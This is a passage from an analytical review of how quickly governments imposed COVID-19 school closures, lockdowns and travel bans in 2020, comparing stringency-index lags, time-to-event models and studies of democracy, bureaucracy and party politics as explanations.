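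South Korea ranks third, second or first for closing schools, depending on how the lag is measured, but does not appear in any ranking based on stay-at-home orders. Ranking countries by lockdown speed would therefore omit one of the countries that other governments later studied most closely.

Italy and Britain reported their first cases at the same time, but Italy ordered people to stay at home two weeks earlier. Counted from the first death, the gap is only one day, because Britain's first death came 13 days after Italy's. Their death tolls on the day of lockdown were also similar, at 463 in Italy (up from 366 the day before) and 360 in Britain. Relative to their own epidemics, the two governments were about equally late. But counts that start from a local event do not show that the British government had been able to watch Italy for two weeks.

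Counting from the first death also makes Italy's response look faster. Secco and Conte date the start of the Italian outbreak to 21 February, the day of that death. The virus had been spreading unnoticed in the north, so Italy detected its epidemic and recorded its first death at almost the same time, whereas South Korea had already been reporting cases for a month.

Other thresholds change the order of the four countries again. New Zealand barred foreign travellers from mainland China on 3 February, 25 days before its first case. Italy stopped flights from China at about the time of its first cases. According to the timeline in *Indirect implications of COVID-19 prevention strategies on non-communicable diseases*, South Korea began turning away foreigners coming from Hubei, the province around Wuhan, on 4 February, 15 days after its first case. Ginzburg and colleagues list Britain among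 the countries that never imposed such a selective entry ban. If the threshold is an index above 80, New Zealand has a lag because its index peaked at 96, but Britain again has no lag to measure.

The index can also make a national response look stricter than it was. The New Statesman named Italy among the countries that already had fairly strict measures when they announced their first death, although Italy's national lockdown began 17 days later. The Italian government sealed off eleven northern towns on the weekend of the announcement. OxCGRT's coders record the strictest policy in force anywhere in a country, so those towns probably account for most of Italy's score.

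### The lags of 148 countries

*The relationship between time to a high COVID-19 response level and timing* (Ma, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest set of figures. It uses OxCGRT's data for 148 countries from 1 January to 1 May 2020 and counts the days from the first reported case to a stringency index above 80. The median lag was 20 days, and the middle half of countries took between 12 and 33 days. The mean was higher, at 26.0 days, because some countries took very long.

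Those quartiles are 21 days apart. Infections doubled every three days in much of Europe before the restrictions. At that rate, 21 days is seven doublings, or a 128-fold increase.

Ma and colleagues also grouped the countries by the date of their first measure of any kind, meaning the first day with an index above zero. All the lags in this table are means, in days.

| First measure | Countries | First case to index above 80 | First measure to index above 80 | Average peak of the index |
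|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 13 January | 6 | 48.1 | 84.6 | 74.6 |
| 13 January to 12 February | 74 | 29.9 | 58.0 | 87.3 |
| 13 February to 11 March | 45 | 22.0 | 26.7 | 84.2 |
| After 11 March | 23 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 83.7 |

On this evidence, governments that began to act earlier took longer to respond after their first case. Those that started before 13 January, mostly in Asia, took almost four times as long as those that started after 11 March, mostly in East and West Africa.

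Calendar dates explain most of the paradox. A government that took its first measure between 1 and 12 January and needed another 84.6 days to pass 80 would have done so between about 25 March and 6 April. All 148 governments had taken some measure by 22 March, and one that started between 12 and 22 March and needed 13.2 days would have passed 80 between about 25 March and 4 April. The average early starter and the average late starter therefore became strict in the same fortnight, and the late starter's lag is about ten weeks shorter because its count began about ten weeks later.

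Three other factors widen the difference. Late starters had seen what happened in Wuhan and Lombardy before they had to decide anything, and their first measures were stricter, with an average index of 20.4 on the first day compared with 12.4 for the earliest group. Some of them probably also detected their first case late because they lacked tests. And the early group includes Singapore and Japan, which kept moderate restrictions in place for months. A long lag before reaching 80 may mean that a government was indecisive or that it was managing without a lockdown, and it is impossible to tell which from the lag alone.

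The early group's average peak is 74.6, below the threshold of 80, so at least one of its six countries can't have passed 80. Japan surely didn't, if its index peaked at 47, as Cross and colleagues report. Ma and colleagues name the United States and Sweden as countries that stayed below 80. Yet they report an average time to pass 80 for every group, without explaining how they treated countries that never passed it. They may have dropped those countries, used the last day of the data, or used the day of each country's own peak.

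They also say Britain reached a high level late, but in Cross and colleagues' data it peaked at 76. The Oxford team revised its entries over time, so the two groups may have used different versions. A revision of a few points could determine whether Britain has a lag at all, which is a good reason not to rely on a single cut-off.

The effect of the missing countries depends on how many there were. If 37 of the 148, a quarter, never passed 80 and Ma and colleagues left them out, the published median of 20 days would describe only the other 111. Half of all 148 countries would have passed 80 only once the 74th of those 111 did, two-thirds of the way through the group when ranked by lag. That country's lag would fall between the published median and the upper quartile of 33 days. The 20-day figure is therefore best read as the typical lag among governments that did become very strict, and as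 a lower limit on the typical lag for governments in general.

### The fortnight in mid-March

Hale and colleagues found the day on which each of 183 countries reached 50 on the containment and health index, and these dates clustered in one fortnight in mid-March. The countries' first cases were more spread out, which implies that governments were not reacting to their own epidemics. Many reached an index of 50 before their tenth case. Governments also took their measures in much the same order, with information campaigns, travel controls and testing coming early and financial support late. They no longer followed a common pattern when they began to relax the rules.

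A score of 50 on the broader index is a much lower bar than 80 on the stringency index, so this doesn't prove that the strictest measures were equally bunched. School closures, which are strict by any standard, do show the same pattern. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues expressed both events in days after 31 December 2019:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Earliest | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reported case | 62 (2 March) | 18.1 | 16 | 101 |
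| National school closure | 77 (17 March) | 7.2 | 51 | 105 |
| Days from first case to closure | 15 | 16.6 | 0 | 76 |

The closures are less than half as spread out as the first cases, while the lag is nearly as spread out as the first cases themselves. The three standard deviations together allow a rough estimate of how closely closures followed cases. Because the lag is the closure date minus the first-case date,

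Var(lag) = Var(closure) + Var(first case) − 2 × Cov(closure, first case)

Substituting the squares of 16.6, 7.2 and 18.1 gives a covariance of about 52. Dividing that by the variance of the first-case dates, about 328, gives 0.16. A country that found its first case ten days later than another therefore closed its schools only about a day and a half later, on average. If governments had been waiting for a fixed stage of their own epidemic, the difference would have been close to ten days. The true link was probably even weaker, because the lags in the table stop at zero and so don't show how long before their first case some governments closed schools.

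Most of the variation in the lag from the first case therefore comes from differences in when countries found the virus, so the lag reveals less than it seems to about how quickly governments decide. The choice of starting event also changes how fast governments appear to have acted. On average, they closed their schools 15 days after their own first case, but 77 days after the first public report of the outbreak. A later section covers why so many of them acted at about the same time.

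### OECD and European countries

Restricting the comparison to richer countries should reduce the differences in testing, but the lags still vary widely. Among Cross and colleagues' nine focus countries, excluding China's odd figure, the first measure came anywhere from 46 days before the first case, in Colombia, to 37 days after it, in Sweden. Norway acted 27 days before its first case and Japan 8 days before. The United States took 12 days, against 34 in the ifo Institute's count. The ifo Institute also counted 3 days for Switzerland, 8 for Ireland, 11 for South Korea, 35 for Belgium and 45 for Britain. Britain therefore looks slow in the ifo Institute's count but quick in Cross and colleagues', where it took two days.

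Most OECD members did little to keep people apart until WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March. Ginzburg and colleagues studied 50 countries, 38 of them OECD members. Only 15 of the 50 had begun to cancel mass events before that date, and only Hong Kong, South Korea and Switzerland had done so more than a week before it.

Ginzburg and colleagues divided countries into richer and poorer groups at the OECD's median income per person, and counted days from each country's hundredth local case. The richer countries closed their primary schools a median of 5.5 days after that case, and the poorer ones a median of three days before it. Among countries that had a national lockdown, the median lag was 13 days for the richer group and 6.5 days for the poorer. Wealth itself may not have slowed governments down, since many of the richer countries were also in Europe and had their outbreaks early.

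They also ranked OECD members from the hundredth case and from 11 March, and the two rankings sometimes differ. Israel was the fifth to lock down counting from its hundredth case, but the eighth counting from 11 March. It closed its borders on the same day as Italy, whose epidemic was far more advanced.

Dye, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *The scale and dynamics of COVID-19 epidemics across Europe*, found an average of 9.0 days (95% confidence interval ± 2.6 days) from the first death to lockdown in 30 European countries. They inferred the lockdown date from the containment and health index, so some of the countries they count as locked down never ordered people to stay at home. The average index in these countries had passed 70 by 16 March. As in the rest of the world, governments introduced their measures within a short period in March.

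Within that short period, the governments were at very different points in their epidemics. Timoner (2020), in *Policy Responsiveness to Coronavirus*, compared European countries' stringency index on the day each reported its thousandth case, instead of counting days. The index was between 85 and 88 in Portugal, Greece and Austria, and above 60 in most countries. In Britain and Spain it was 11, the score for a national information campaign alone.

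This comparison has a usual weakness: a country that tests more reaches its thousandth case sooner. But it shows a difference between two governments that look alike on the index. Spain went from 10 cases to 1,000 in 11 days, and raised its index to 47 on 9 March, when it had more than 1,500 cases. Britain took about four weeks to go from 10 cases to 1,000, and its index was still 11 when it got there.

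## Comparing countries with time-to-event models

A regression of each country's response lag on features such as its wealth or number of hospital beds can't fully explain why some governments took longer than others. It leaves out the governments that never reached the policy threshold. It also can't handle causes that change daily, above all the number of cases, because no single value describes what a government faced while it was deciding.

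Asking only whether a government had acted by a certain date avoids the problem of missing lags but discards the timing. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues found that 165 of 186 countries had closed their schools nationally by 1 June 2020, so a yes-or-no comparison on that date would hide almost all the differences in speed. *CleanSurvival*, a paper on preparing data for time-to-event analysis, warns that both shortcuts lose a lot of information.

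Time-to-event models, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive, avoid both problems. They estimate the hazard, which is the chance that an event happens on a particular day if it has not happened yet.

### Five invented countries

Suppose a tracker covers five countries for 30 days, and an international body raises an alarm at the end of day 20. The event being timed is a country closing its schools.

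| Country | First case | Schools closed | Lag | Days of waiting before the alarm | Days of waiting after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 8 | Day 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | Day 17 | Day 22 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | Day 14 | Day 23 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| D | Day 10 | Not by day 30 | More than 20 | 10 | 10 |
| E | Day 24 | Not by day 30 | More than 6 | 0 | 6 |

Countries D and E are censored, meaning the event had not occurred when the data ended. The median lag without them is five days, but this excludes the slowest country.

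We can calculate the hazard from all five countries. Two days after the first case, one of the five closes its schools, so the hazard is 1/5. On day five, one of the remaining four does, so it is 1/4. E's record stops after six days, which leaves only C and D under observation with open schools. One of them closes its schools on day nine, so the hazard is 1/2. The estimated share of countries with open schools is then 4/5 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.3. This is the first day the share is below half, so the median lag is nine days. Ginzburg and colleagues used this method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

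The method assumes that censored countries have the same prospects as those still under observation, as the tutorial *Survival Analysis Part I* explains. This assumption is doubtful for E, which drops out because its first case came late. In 2020, countries with late first cases tended to have short lags.

The alarm is a covariate (an explanatory variable) that changes over time. Before it, the countries spent a total of 21 days waiting and one acted. After it, they spent a total of 21 days waiting and two acted, so the hazard doubled. Averaging the lags suggests the opposite, because A acted before the alarm and took two days, while B and C acted after it and took an average of seven. A government that waits a long time is more likely to still be waiting when an alarm comes, so the alarm appears to have slowed governments down. Splitting each country's record into days avoids this error.

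### Siedschlag and Yan's model

Siedschlag and Yan applied this approach to the first domestic measure after a country's first case. They set a low threshold, counting any of seven kinds of measure, from school closures to limits on domestic travel. Even a recommendation to work from home was enough.

Their model, called complementary log-log, is

p = 1 − exp(−exp(η)), with η = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + μt

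where

- p is the chance that a government that has not yet acted does so on day t after its first case,
- the x's are the covariates, some fixed and some changing daily, and the β's are their coefficients,
- μ is a daily trend, and η also includes a constant.

The inner term, exp(η), is the rate at which governments act, treated as steady within each day. Adding b to η multiplies that rate by exp(b), so exponentiating a coefficient gives a hazard ratio. The coefficient for days after WHO's pandemic announcement is 2.072, so the hazard ratio is exp(2.072), or about 7.9. If a government had a 3% chance of acting on a day before the announcement, it would have a 21% chance on a day afterwards. That is slightly less than 7.9 times as high, because a probability can't exceed 100%.

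The table shows converted estimates from the model version that uses cumulative cases, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Difference | Hazard of a first domestic measure multiplied by | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day falls after 11 March | 7.9 | 5.0 to 12.7 |
| Ten more points of health system capacity | 0.74 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Ten more percentage points of the population aged 60 or over | 1.7 | 1.1 to 2.6 |
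| Twice as many confirmed cases per person | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.4 |
| Economy twice as large | 1.1 | 0.9 to 1.2 |
| Ten more points of trade openness | 0.90 | 0.64 to 1.25 |

The capacity score runs from 0 to 100 and covers staff and facilities in hospitals, clinics and community care. It comes from the 2019 Global Health Security Index, a rating of countries' readiness for epidemics. The countries in the study averaged 28 points.

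The hazard also fell by about 3% with each day since the first case. This could happen even if no government became more reluctant over time, because quick governments act early, so slow ones make up a growing share of those still waiting.

Censoring hardly matters here because nearly every country took a first measure within the period covered. The data contain 1,445 country-days (one country on one day), and governments took their first measure on about 6% of them, or roughly 87 first measures among 90 countries. The model's main advantage here is that it can use daily case numbers and the date of the announcement.

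### The missing fast governments

Siedschlag and Yan's summary describes an analysis of 124 countries, but the results above cover at most 90. The model can include only positive lags, so it leaves out governments that acted before their first case. Missing data can't be the main reason for the smaller sample, because the paper's model of reaching maximum restrictions uses the same country characteristics and still covers 123 countries.

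The missing governments, more than a quarter of the sample, were the fastest by this measure. The results therefore describe what sped up governments that had not acted by their first case. If the missing countries mostly had weak health systems, the true link between weak systems and early action is stronger than estimated. Siedschlag and Yan don't list these countries, so it is hard to check whether they did.

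Counting from the same date for every country would keep them in the analysis. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues did this for school closures and included 143 countries when they counted from 31 December, compared with 128 when they counted from each country's first case.

### How much of the jump was due to WHO

The estimate of 7.9 compares the days up to 11 March with the days after it. Every country passed that date at the same time, so the estimate includes the effect of anything else that changed worldwide around then. Italy had just locked down, cases outside China were rising fast, and governments could see their neighbours closing schools. The model controls for a country's own cases but not for cases or policies elsewhere. Its time trend counts days since each country's first case, so it doesn't capture a worldwide trend either.

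A ratio this large doesn't require a jump on 11 March. If the hazard had risen smoothly by 8% every day, its average over the 20 days after that date would still have been about 7.7 times its average over the 40 days before. A rise that steep is plausible, since the curve that Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues fitted to school closures was climbing by about 16% a day around 11 March. Their curve is smooth by construction, so it can't rule out a jump. But because a smooth rise could also produce Siedschlag and Yan's estimate, that estimate isn't evidence of a jump.

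Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues make an even bolder claim about WHO's emergency declaration at the end of January, reporting that countries were 42 times more likely to close their schools ten days after it than seven days after it. They calculated this from the shape of the same kind of curve, in which the hazard grows with time as t^(ρ−1). With ρ estimated at 11.48, the ratio is (10/7)^10.48, or 42. But the first national closure in their data came 20 days after the declaration, later than both of the days they compare, so the figure is not evidence about WHO's influence.

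A better test would estimate a separate hazard for each calendar day and check whether it jumped on 12 March. But a jump could also reflect other news that week. Attributing it to WHO's announcement would require a reason to expect the announcement to affect some countries more than others, such as a law that tied emergency powers to it.

### Summan and Nandi's two models

Summan and Nandi (2021), in *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission*, studied national school closures, travel bans and lockdowns up to 29 April 2020. On average, governments closed schools 13 days after the first case, banned non-essential travel from abroad after 18 days and locked down after 21. Summan and Nandi counted any action before the first case as a lag of zero. This keeps the fastest governments in the data, but treats a government that acted a month before its first case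 the same as one that acted on the day of the first case.

They used both of the shortcuts described above instead of a time-to-event model. Their delay model estimates how long governments took to act, and covers only those that acted within 30 or 45 days. Their window model estimates how likely a government was to act within that period. The results for income seem to conflict. The delay model gives weak evidence that high-income countries tended to take longer, but in the window model they were more likely than low-income countries to lock down within 30 days.

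Both can be true. Suppose four of ten poor countries lock down on day 5 and the other six never do, while nine of ten rich countries lock down on day 15. The poor countries look faster in a delay model because it leaves out the six that never acted, while the rich countries look more responsive in a window model because it ignores the ten-day difference. A time-to-event model would use all twenty countries and show how the comparison changed from day to day.

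(The size of the effects in the window model is hard to interpret. Summan and Nandi label them odds ratios, which a probit model, the type they used, does not produce.)

The delay model also leaves out the date of the first case. In the window model, countries with later first cases were clearly more likely to act in time. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues found that richer, more populous and better prepared countries detected the virus earlier. Their long lags may therefore partly reflect the earlier dates of their first cases. This could explain at least part of Summan and Nandi's finding that large and well-prepared countries took longer to respond.

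### Why weaker health systems may have acted sooner

In Summan and Nandi's data, countries below the median preparedness score took an average of 10 days to respond, while those above it took 22. This is one of the largest differences they found. Siedschlag and Yan similarly estimate that countries with more hospital capacity took longer to respond.

One is that governments with few hospital beds had more to fear. Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira-Font (2021), in *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments' Policy Responses*, describe a government that chooses between soft measures and hard ones that cost it lost production. In their model, people die only when infections exceed what the health system can treat:

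deaths = d × max(n − c, 0)

where n is the number of infected people, c is the system's capacity and d is the death rate among those it can't treat. If a government expects c to stay above n under soft measures, hard measures look like a pure loss. If it expects the system to be overwhelmed, imposing hard measures early is never worse than imposing them late. Delay therefore comes from overrating the health system or underrating the virus.

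Confidence in a health system's greater capacity would have been harmful, because when infections double every three days, a system with four times the capacity fills up only six days later.

Bel and colleagues tested the idea on 36 OECD countries and found that those with higher health spending per person tended to act more slowly. Health spending accounted for about 27% of their model's explanatory power. But they measured slowness by the number of confirmed cases per million people when hard measures began. Countries that spend more on health may also test more, so some of the apparent delay could come from detecting a larger share of cases.

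The second possible reason is that the response lag looks shorter where weak testing delays detection of the first case. Siedschlag and Yan added a score for early detection to their model and report that the result for capacity held. That helps, but the score rates laboratories and surveillance in 2019, which may not match how quickly a country found this virus. Their only control for the calendar is a single step at 11 March, so countries with early first cases may still look slow, for the same reason as in Summan and Nandi's delay model.

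Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that the link between preparedness and later school closures is not purely a measurement error. They measured each country's lag from its first case, and again from 31 December so that the date of its first case no longer affected the lag. The link was exactly as strong both times, and income and population had no clear effect either time. Their preparedness score covers emergency planning and communication rather than hospital beds, but the results suggest that better prepared countries did close their schools later.

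The third reason is that better prepared countries may have had alternatives, such as testing and tracing. Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that these countries understood when strict measures were necessary. Their data can't distinguish this understanding from overconfidence, because both would appear as a late closure.

A later study, *Governance in Crisis* (Abdel-Motaal and Chun, 2025), seems to contradict this. It found that countries with more effective governments closed their schools sooner. Ten days after the first case, schools were still open in 18 of 42 highly rated countries, compared with 32 of 55 poorly rated ones. The comparison was not adjusted for income, the date of the first case or anything else. If it also leaves out countries that closed schools before their first case, the poorly rated group is missing fast governments such as Yemen's and Guinea-Bissau's.

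### Age, economic size and trade

COVID-19 was most dangerous to old people, so governments with older populations had more reason to act quickly. Siedschlag and Yan's estimate fits this, but Summan and Nandi's averages don't. In their data, countries with relatively few children took an average of 22 days to respond and those with many took 11, although they write that older populations acted earlier. After they adjusted for other factors, age made no clear difference. Older countries tend to have better health systems (the correlation in Siedschlag and Yan's data is 0.61), so a model can detect an effect of age only if it can separate it from the effect of health systems. The effect of age is much less certain than the effect of health capacity.

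Governments of larger economies took longer to reach their own maximum level of response, but the size of the economy made no clear difference to when they started. Doubling the size of the economy multiplied the hazard of reaching the maximum by 0.85. Siedschlag and Yan suggest that small economies are better at reacting to shocks. Another possibility is that large countries have more regions where a later outbreak can push the national index to a new peak.

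Their results also show that more open economies reached their maximum more slowly, although they write that these economies reached it faster, and their institute repeats this on its website. When they count from the first case, the coefficient on trade openness is −0.043 per point, so ten more points of openness multiply the hazard of reaching the maximum by 0.65. The coefficient is also negative in every other version of their model for the maximum. They probably didn't reverse the scale by accident, because the paper defines a higher score as more open, and the score is higher in countries with strong health systems and large economies. They make a similar mistake about economic growth, which they describe as speeding up the first measures although its coefficient is negative.

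No later version has corrected this, and the entries for Siedschlag and Yan's working paper in the economics catalogues IDEAS and EconPapers list no journal article. Bel and colleagues' results support the table rather than the summary. They found that governments of countries with more trade and tourism waited until they had more cases before acting, presumably because closing borders would cost them more. But Nazif-Muñoz and colleagues found that more globalised countries closed their schools sooner, with the hazard of closure 1.74 times as high for each standard deviation increase in their globalisation index. That index includes social and political ties as well as trade, so a country could score highly without depending heavily on imports and exports.

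## Testing whether democracy, bureaucracy or party politics explains the lag

Countries with strong health systems closed their schools later, but many of them are also democracies with professional civil services, so their political systems might explain the delay rather than their health systems. Political scientists began testing this within months of the first closures and reached opposite conclusions about democracy.

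### The rival predictions

There are good reasons to expect a democracy to respond slowly. Closing schools, banning meetings and keeping people at home all restrict rights that a democracy's constitution protects. A policy may also need the agreement of coalition partners, a second chamber or regional governments, which political scientists call veto players. Parents and businesses, who bear much of the burden of a closure, have organisations to lobby for them.

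In *Precaution and proportionality in pandemic politics*, Cronert (2022) argues that democracies have more reason to respond fast because elected leaders fear losing office if voters blame them for deaths, whereas an autocrat depends on a much smaller group of supporters and can suppress criticism. Cronert cites research on natural disasters, which found that a disaster can threaten an autocrat by setting off protests, but that the death toll affects his hold on power less than it affects an elected leader's. The argument assumes that voters reward early restrictions, and there is some evidence that they did. Western Europeans who had experienced a lockdown reported 4% stronger support for the prime minister's party than those who had not yet had one.

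Cronert adds a prediction about bureaucracy, based on two strategies for handling an epidemic. Under a precautionary strategy, the whole population makes sacrifices early to protect vulnerable people. Under a proportional strategy, the government isolates infected people, advises vulnerable people to protect themselves and holds back burdensome measures until it needs them. Politicians under pressure tend to favour the precautionary strategy, while health officials tend to favour the proportional one. In Denmark, the two groups normally get on well, but they clashed sharply over COVID-19.

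In theory, a capable bureaucracy delays closures because it can offer alternatives such as contact tracing and its experts have more say. Politicians can also shift responsibility onto those experts, which weakens the electoral pressure to act immediately.

### Evidence that democracies were slower

Cheibub, Hong and Przeworski (2020), in *Rights and Deaths*, examined how far the virus had spread when governments closed schools and workplaces, banned public meetings and imposed compulsory lockdowns. Democracies reacted more slowly than autocracies, and the most solidly democratic countries were particularly slow. Cheibub and colleagues concluded that entrenched rights are difficult to restrict. But many democracies took the same steps as autocracies once the threat of death became severe enough. The democracies also differed greatly from one another, and the paper could not explain why.

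Simpler comparisons also suggest that democracies responded more slowly. *Authoritarianism vs. democracy* (2020) uses Kaplan–Meier curves to compare how long four types of regime took to lock down, across 143 countries. It concludes that democracy is "time-costly", although emergency pressure pushes democracies towards the solutions that autocracies choose. Sebhatu and colleagues also found that stronger democracies were slower to act.

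In Ginzburg and colleagues' sample of 50 countries, the more democratic ones took longer to close primary and secondary schools. But so did richer countries and those where people trust each other more. High income was associated with later adoption of six of the ten measures in the study, and high trust with later adoption of seven. Comparing countries on one of these characteristics at a time can't show which of them caused the delay.

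### Cronert's evidence that elections speed closure

Cronert separated democracy from the quality of the bureaucracy. He studied school closures in up to 170 countries between 28 January and 7 April 2020, by which time only Nicaragua had not closed any. For each country, he used the first closure that a national or regional government ordered or advised. Where UNESCO's dates disagreed with OxCGRT's, he checked the original sources, which few other studies did.

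He used a Cox model, a time-to-event model that makes no assumption about how the hazard changes over time. He compared only countries that reported their first case on the same day, and adjusted for region and the number of confirmed cases. Each extra point on a ten-point scale of electoral democracy raised the hazard of closing schools by about 35%. Each extra point of government effectiveness, a rating that covers public services and the civil service, lowered that hazard by 32%.

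The next table converts these results into days. Each row compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th. That is roughly the difference between Chile and Turkey for democracy, and between Italy and Egypt for effectiveness.

| Difference between the countries | Expected change in the date of school closure |
|---|---|
| More democratic | 8 to 11 days sooner |
| More democratic, both with low effectiveness | 12 to 16 days sooner |
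| More democratic, both with high effectiveness | 5 to 7 days sooner |
| More effective government | About 8 days later |
| More effective government, both with low democracy | 4 to 6 days later |
| More effective government, both with high democracy | 13 to 14 days later |

As predicted, democracy speeds up school closures less where the bureaucracy is strong. Cronert also split democracy into party competition and voter participation, and only competition was associated with faster closure. A country resembling Spain on both measures would close its schools four to seven days before one resembling Iran, but a country like Belarus, with high turnout and little competition, would be no faster than Iran. This fits the idea that politicians act faster because they fear losing elections.

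Comparing countries with the same first-case date removes much of the calendar problem described in the previous section, but a testing problem remains. If two countries report their first case on the same day, the one with worse laboratories probably has more undetected infections and so more reason to hurry. Cronert reran the model assuming that the least democratic and least effective countries reported cases a week late and missed half of them, and the results held. But this adjustment covered only 17% of the countries, so the delay he attributes to effective government may still be somewhat too large.

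### Why careful studies disagree

Cronert's two main effects pull in opposite directions, which may explain much of the conflict with Cheibub and colleagues. Suppose one country scores a point higher than another on both democracy and effectiveness. Its hazard of closing schools is

1.35 × 0.68 = 0.92

times the other's, or 8% lower. If it scores five points higher on both, its hazard is about a third lower. A study that doesn't separate democracy from effectiveness would therefore find well-run democracies slow, even if elections made their politicians act sooner.

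The estimated effect of democracy also depends on whether a study compares policies at one point in the outbreak or the speed of the response. *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2021) found that one standard deviation more democracy made containment policy 0.4 standard deviations weaker at a country's tenth confirmed case. For the same countries, it also found that democracies responded faster. The paper uses instrumental variables, a method that relies only on the part of the variation in democracy that outside factors predict.

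According to the review *COVID-19 and democracy*, Chiplunkar and Das found that non-democracies were stricter before their first case, but that democracies had caught up on containment within a week of their own first case. If democracies tended to detect the virus earlier, they reached their first and tenth cases when few governments anywhere had imposed many restrictions. They would then look lax when compared by case count, even if they acted no later than other countries by date.

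A 2023 event-history study in the journal *Democratization* is harder to reconcile with Cronert's. It also used Cox models, and timed eight closure and travel measures in 186 countries from 30 January 2020. Each level of strictness was a separate outcome, so advice to stay at home was analysed separately from an order to do so. Most differences between liberal democracies and other regimes were very small and statistically insignificant. The few exceptions did not consistently favour either group. For example, less democratic regimes were slower to require the cancellation of public events, but some of them were quicker to impose the tightest limits on gatherings. The overall result held across 3,696 models, which also covered economic support and varied the starting event, the controls and the regime classification.

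The two studies start their counts only two days apart, both adjust for government effectiveness, and some of the 3,696 models use the same democracy index as Cronert's study. None of these choices can explain why the studies disagree.

The control variables might help explain why the *Democratization* study found no effect of elections. Its fuller models include the previous day's stringency index, which itself depends on how quickly a government has acted. If elections prompt a government to cancel events early, the index rises, and when schools close soon after, the model may attribute the closures to the index rather than to elections. But the study also found no effect in simpler models without the index, so the controls can't be the full explanation.

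Cronert's more carefully checked dates are another possible reason, since errors in dates make a real effect harder to detect. But he found broadly similar patterns for most other closures using unchecked OxCGRT data. Running both sets of models on the same school-closure dates would show how much the dates matter. Until someone does that, Cronert's result for democracy is plausible but far from settled.

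Cronert's results had one exception, which was that more democratic countries were no faster to issue stay-at-home rules, the measure on the list that most restricts personal freedom. Respect for rights may have offset the electoral pressure in this case. If so, Cheibub and colleagues could be right that democracies were reluctant to restrict rights, even if democracies closed their schools sooner. Studies of freedom itself disagree. *The value conflict between freedom and security* cites one that found freer European countries reacted more slowly and another that found no link between freedom and the timing of lockdowns.

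### Was a late closure a deliberate choice?

Cronert argues that a capable government may close its schools late because it has chosen a proportional strategy. This can be tested, because a government that is simply slow should be late with everything, while one that has chosen to rely on other measures should introduce those early.

Cronert repeated the analysis for six other closures and four less disruptive health measures, in 146 to 161 countries. More effective governments generally imposed closures later but introduced information campaigns, comprehensive testing, contact tracing and the isolation of elderly people sooner. Simple inertia can't explain this pattern, because it would have delayed the health measures too.

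He also found that the bureaucracy's influence over policy made more difference than its professionalism, and that the state's capacity to raise taxes or use force made no difference. This supports the idea that officials had argued for waiting.

Singapore began screening travellers from Wuhan on 2 January and kept adding measures, but its schools stayed open until 7 April, 75 days after its first case. The education minister said that Singapore still had options, unlike countries "forced into sudden school closures". El Salvador's president also considered how well his country could cope, but decided to close schools early. On 11 March, before the country had a single confirmed case, he announced a three-week closure, saying that even Italy and South Korea were unprepared for the pandemic and that El Salvador was much less prepared than they were.

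Egypt also closed its schools late, 30 days after its first case, but its government was no more effective than El Salvador's. On 9 March its education minister warned that a closure would harm tourism, aviation and the stock exchange. A long lag can therefore reflect confidence in alternatives to closing schools or reluctance to harm the economy. But the capable autocracies of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia closed their schools rather quickly.

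Britain's delay was deliberate, but that doesn't make it a success. The government had been among the first in Europe to test and trace. On 12 March the prime minister said the scientific advice was that closing schools could do more harm than good at that time. The next day Britain began testing mainly people sick enough for hospital, giving up much of the testing and tracing that might have justified waiting. Its schools stayed open for another week. The prime minister's chief adviser later testified that he had been afraid to push for a change of course in case he was wrong. Expert advice had made it politically difficult to act sooner.

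(Cronert gives Britain's lag as 47 days, which counts to the announcement on 18 March. Singapore's 75 days count to the closure itself.)

The evidence on testing and tracing is also limited because trackers record whether a government had a tracing policy but not how many contacts its tracers found, and because CoronaNet's coders often disagreed about how to classify testing policies. A stricter test would compare only capable governments, to see whether those with effective tracing were the ones that waited. Cronert's results make it likely that many late closures were deliberate, but they don't show that waiting was wise. He acknowledges that capable governments may have been overconfident.

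### Party politics in Europe

Party ideology gives no clear prediction either. Right-wing parties might resist closures to protect businesses, but many of them favour a strong state and have older voters, whom the virus threatened most. In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer tested party ideology and other political factors in 26 European democracies. They concluded that politics explained almost nothing about containment policies in the first wave but a good deal in later ones.

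They give two reasons for the change. In spring 2020 governments knew too little to choose between strategies, and voters rallied behind whoever was in office. Opposition parties cooperated with governments. Belgium's minority government made a deal with the opposition, and in the Netherlands an opposition politician temporarily became health minister. By autumn governments had seen several strategies at work, and criticising restrictions could win votes.

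This study measures the level of the stringency index each day, not the response lag. Its main analysis starts the first wave on 25 March 2020, when most of these governments had already acted, and ends it on 9 May. The model (ordinary least squares, a standard regression) includes the previous day's level of the index. The table shows the estimated daily effect of some of the political factors on the index, with standard errors in brackets.

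| Political factor | First wave | Later waves |
|---|---|---|
| Prime minister's party further right, by one standard deviation | 0.135 (0.110) | 0.105 (0.036) |
| More divided government | −0.409 (0.444) | −0.707 (0.219) |
| More divided opposition | −1.432 (0.698) | 0.511 (0.195) |
| More trust between people | −0.141 (0.169) | −0.156 (0.070) |

The daily estimate for party ideology is slightly smaller in the later waves, and the one for trust is almost the same. Both became statistically significant because the later period was longer and the estimates were more precise. To get the long-run effect, we divide the daily effect by one minus the coefficient on the previous day's index. That coefficient was 0.931 in the first wave and 0.964 later. Having a prime minister whose party is one standard deviation further right is therefore associated with an index 2.0 points higher in the first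 wave and 2.9 points higher later. Both effects are small on a scale of 100, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that they differ.

A divided opposition was associated with looser rules in the first wave but stricter ones later, which fits the return of normal party competition. But the first-wave results for ideology and trust are better read as uncertain than as proof that politics had no effect.

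Plümper and Neumayer found only tentative evidence on how party ideology related to response speed in Europe. Toshkov and colleagues linked left-leaning prime ministers to earlier school closures, but their estimates adjusted only for population size. In the United States, by contrast, the governor's party strongly influenced a state's containment policies from the start.

### Federalism and institutional friction

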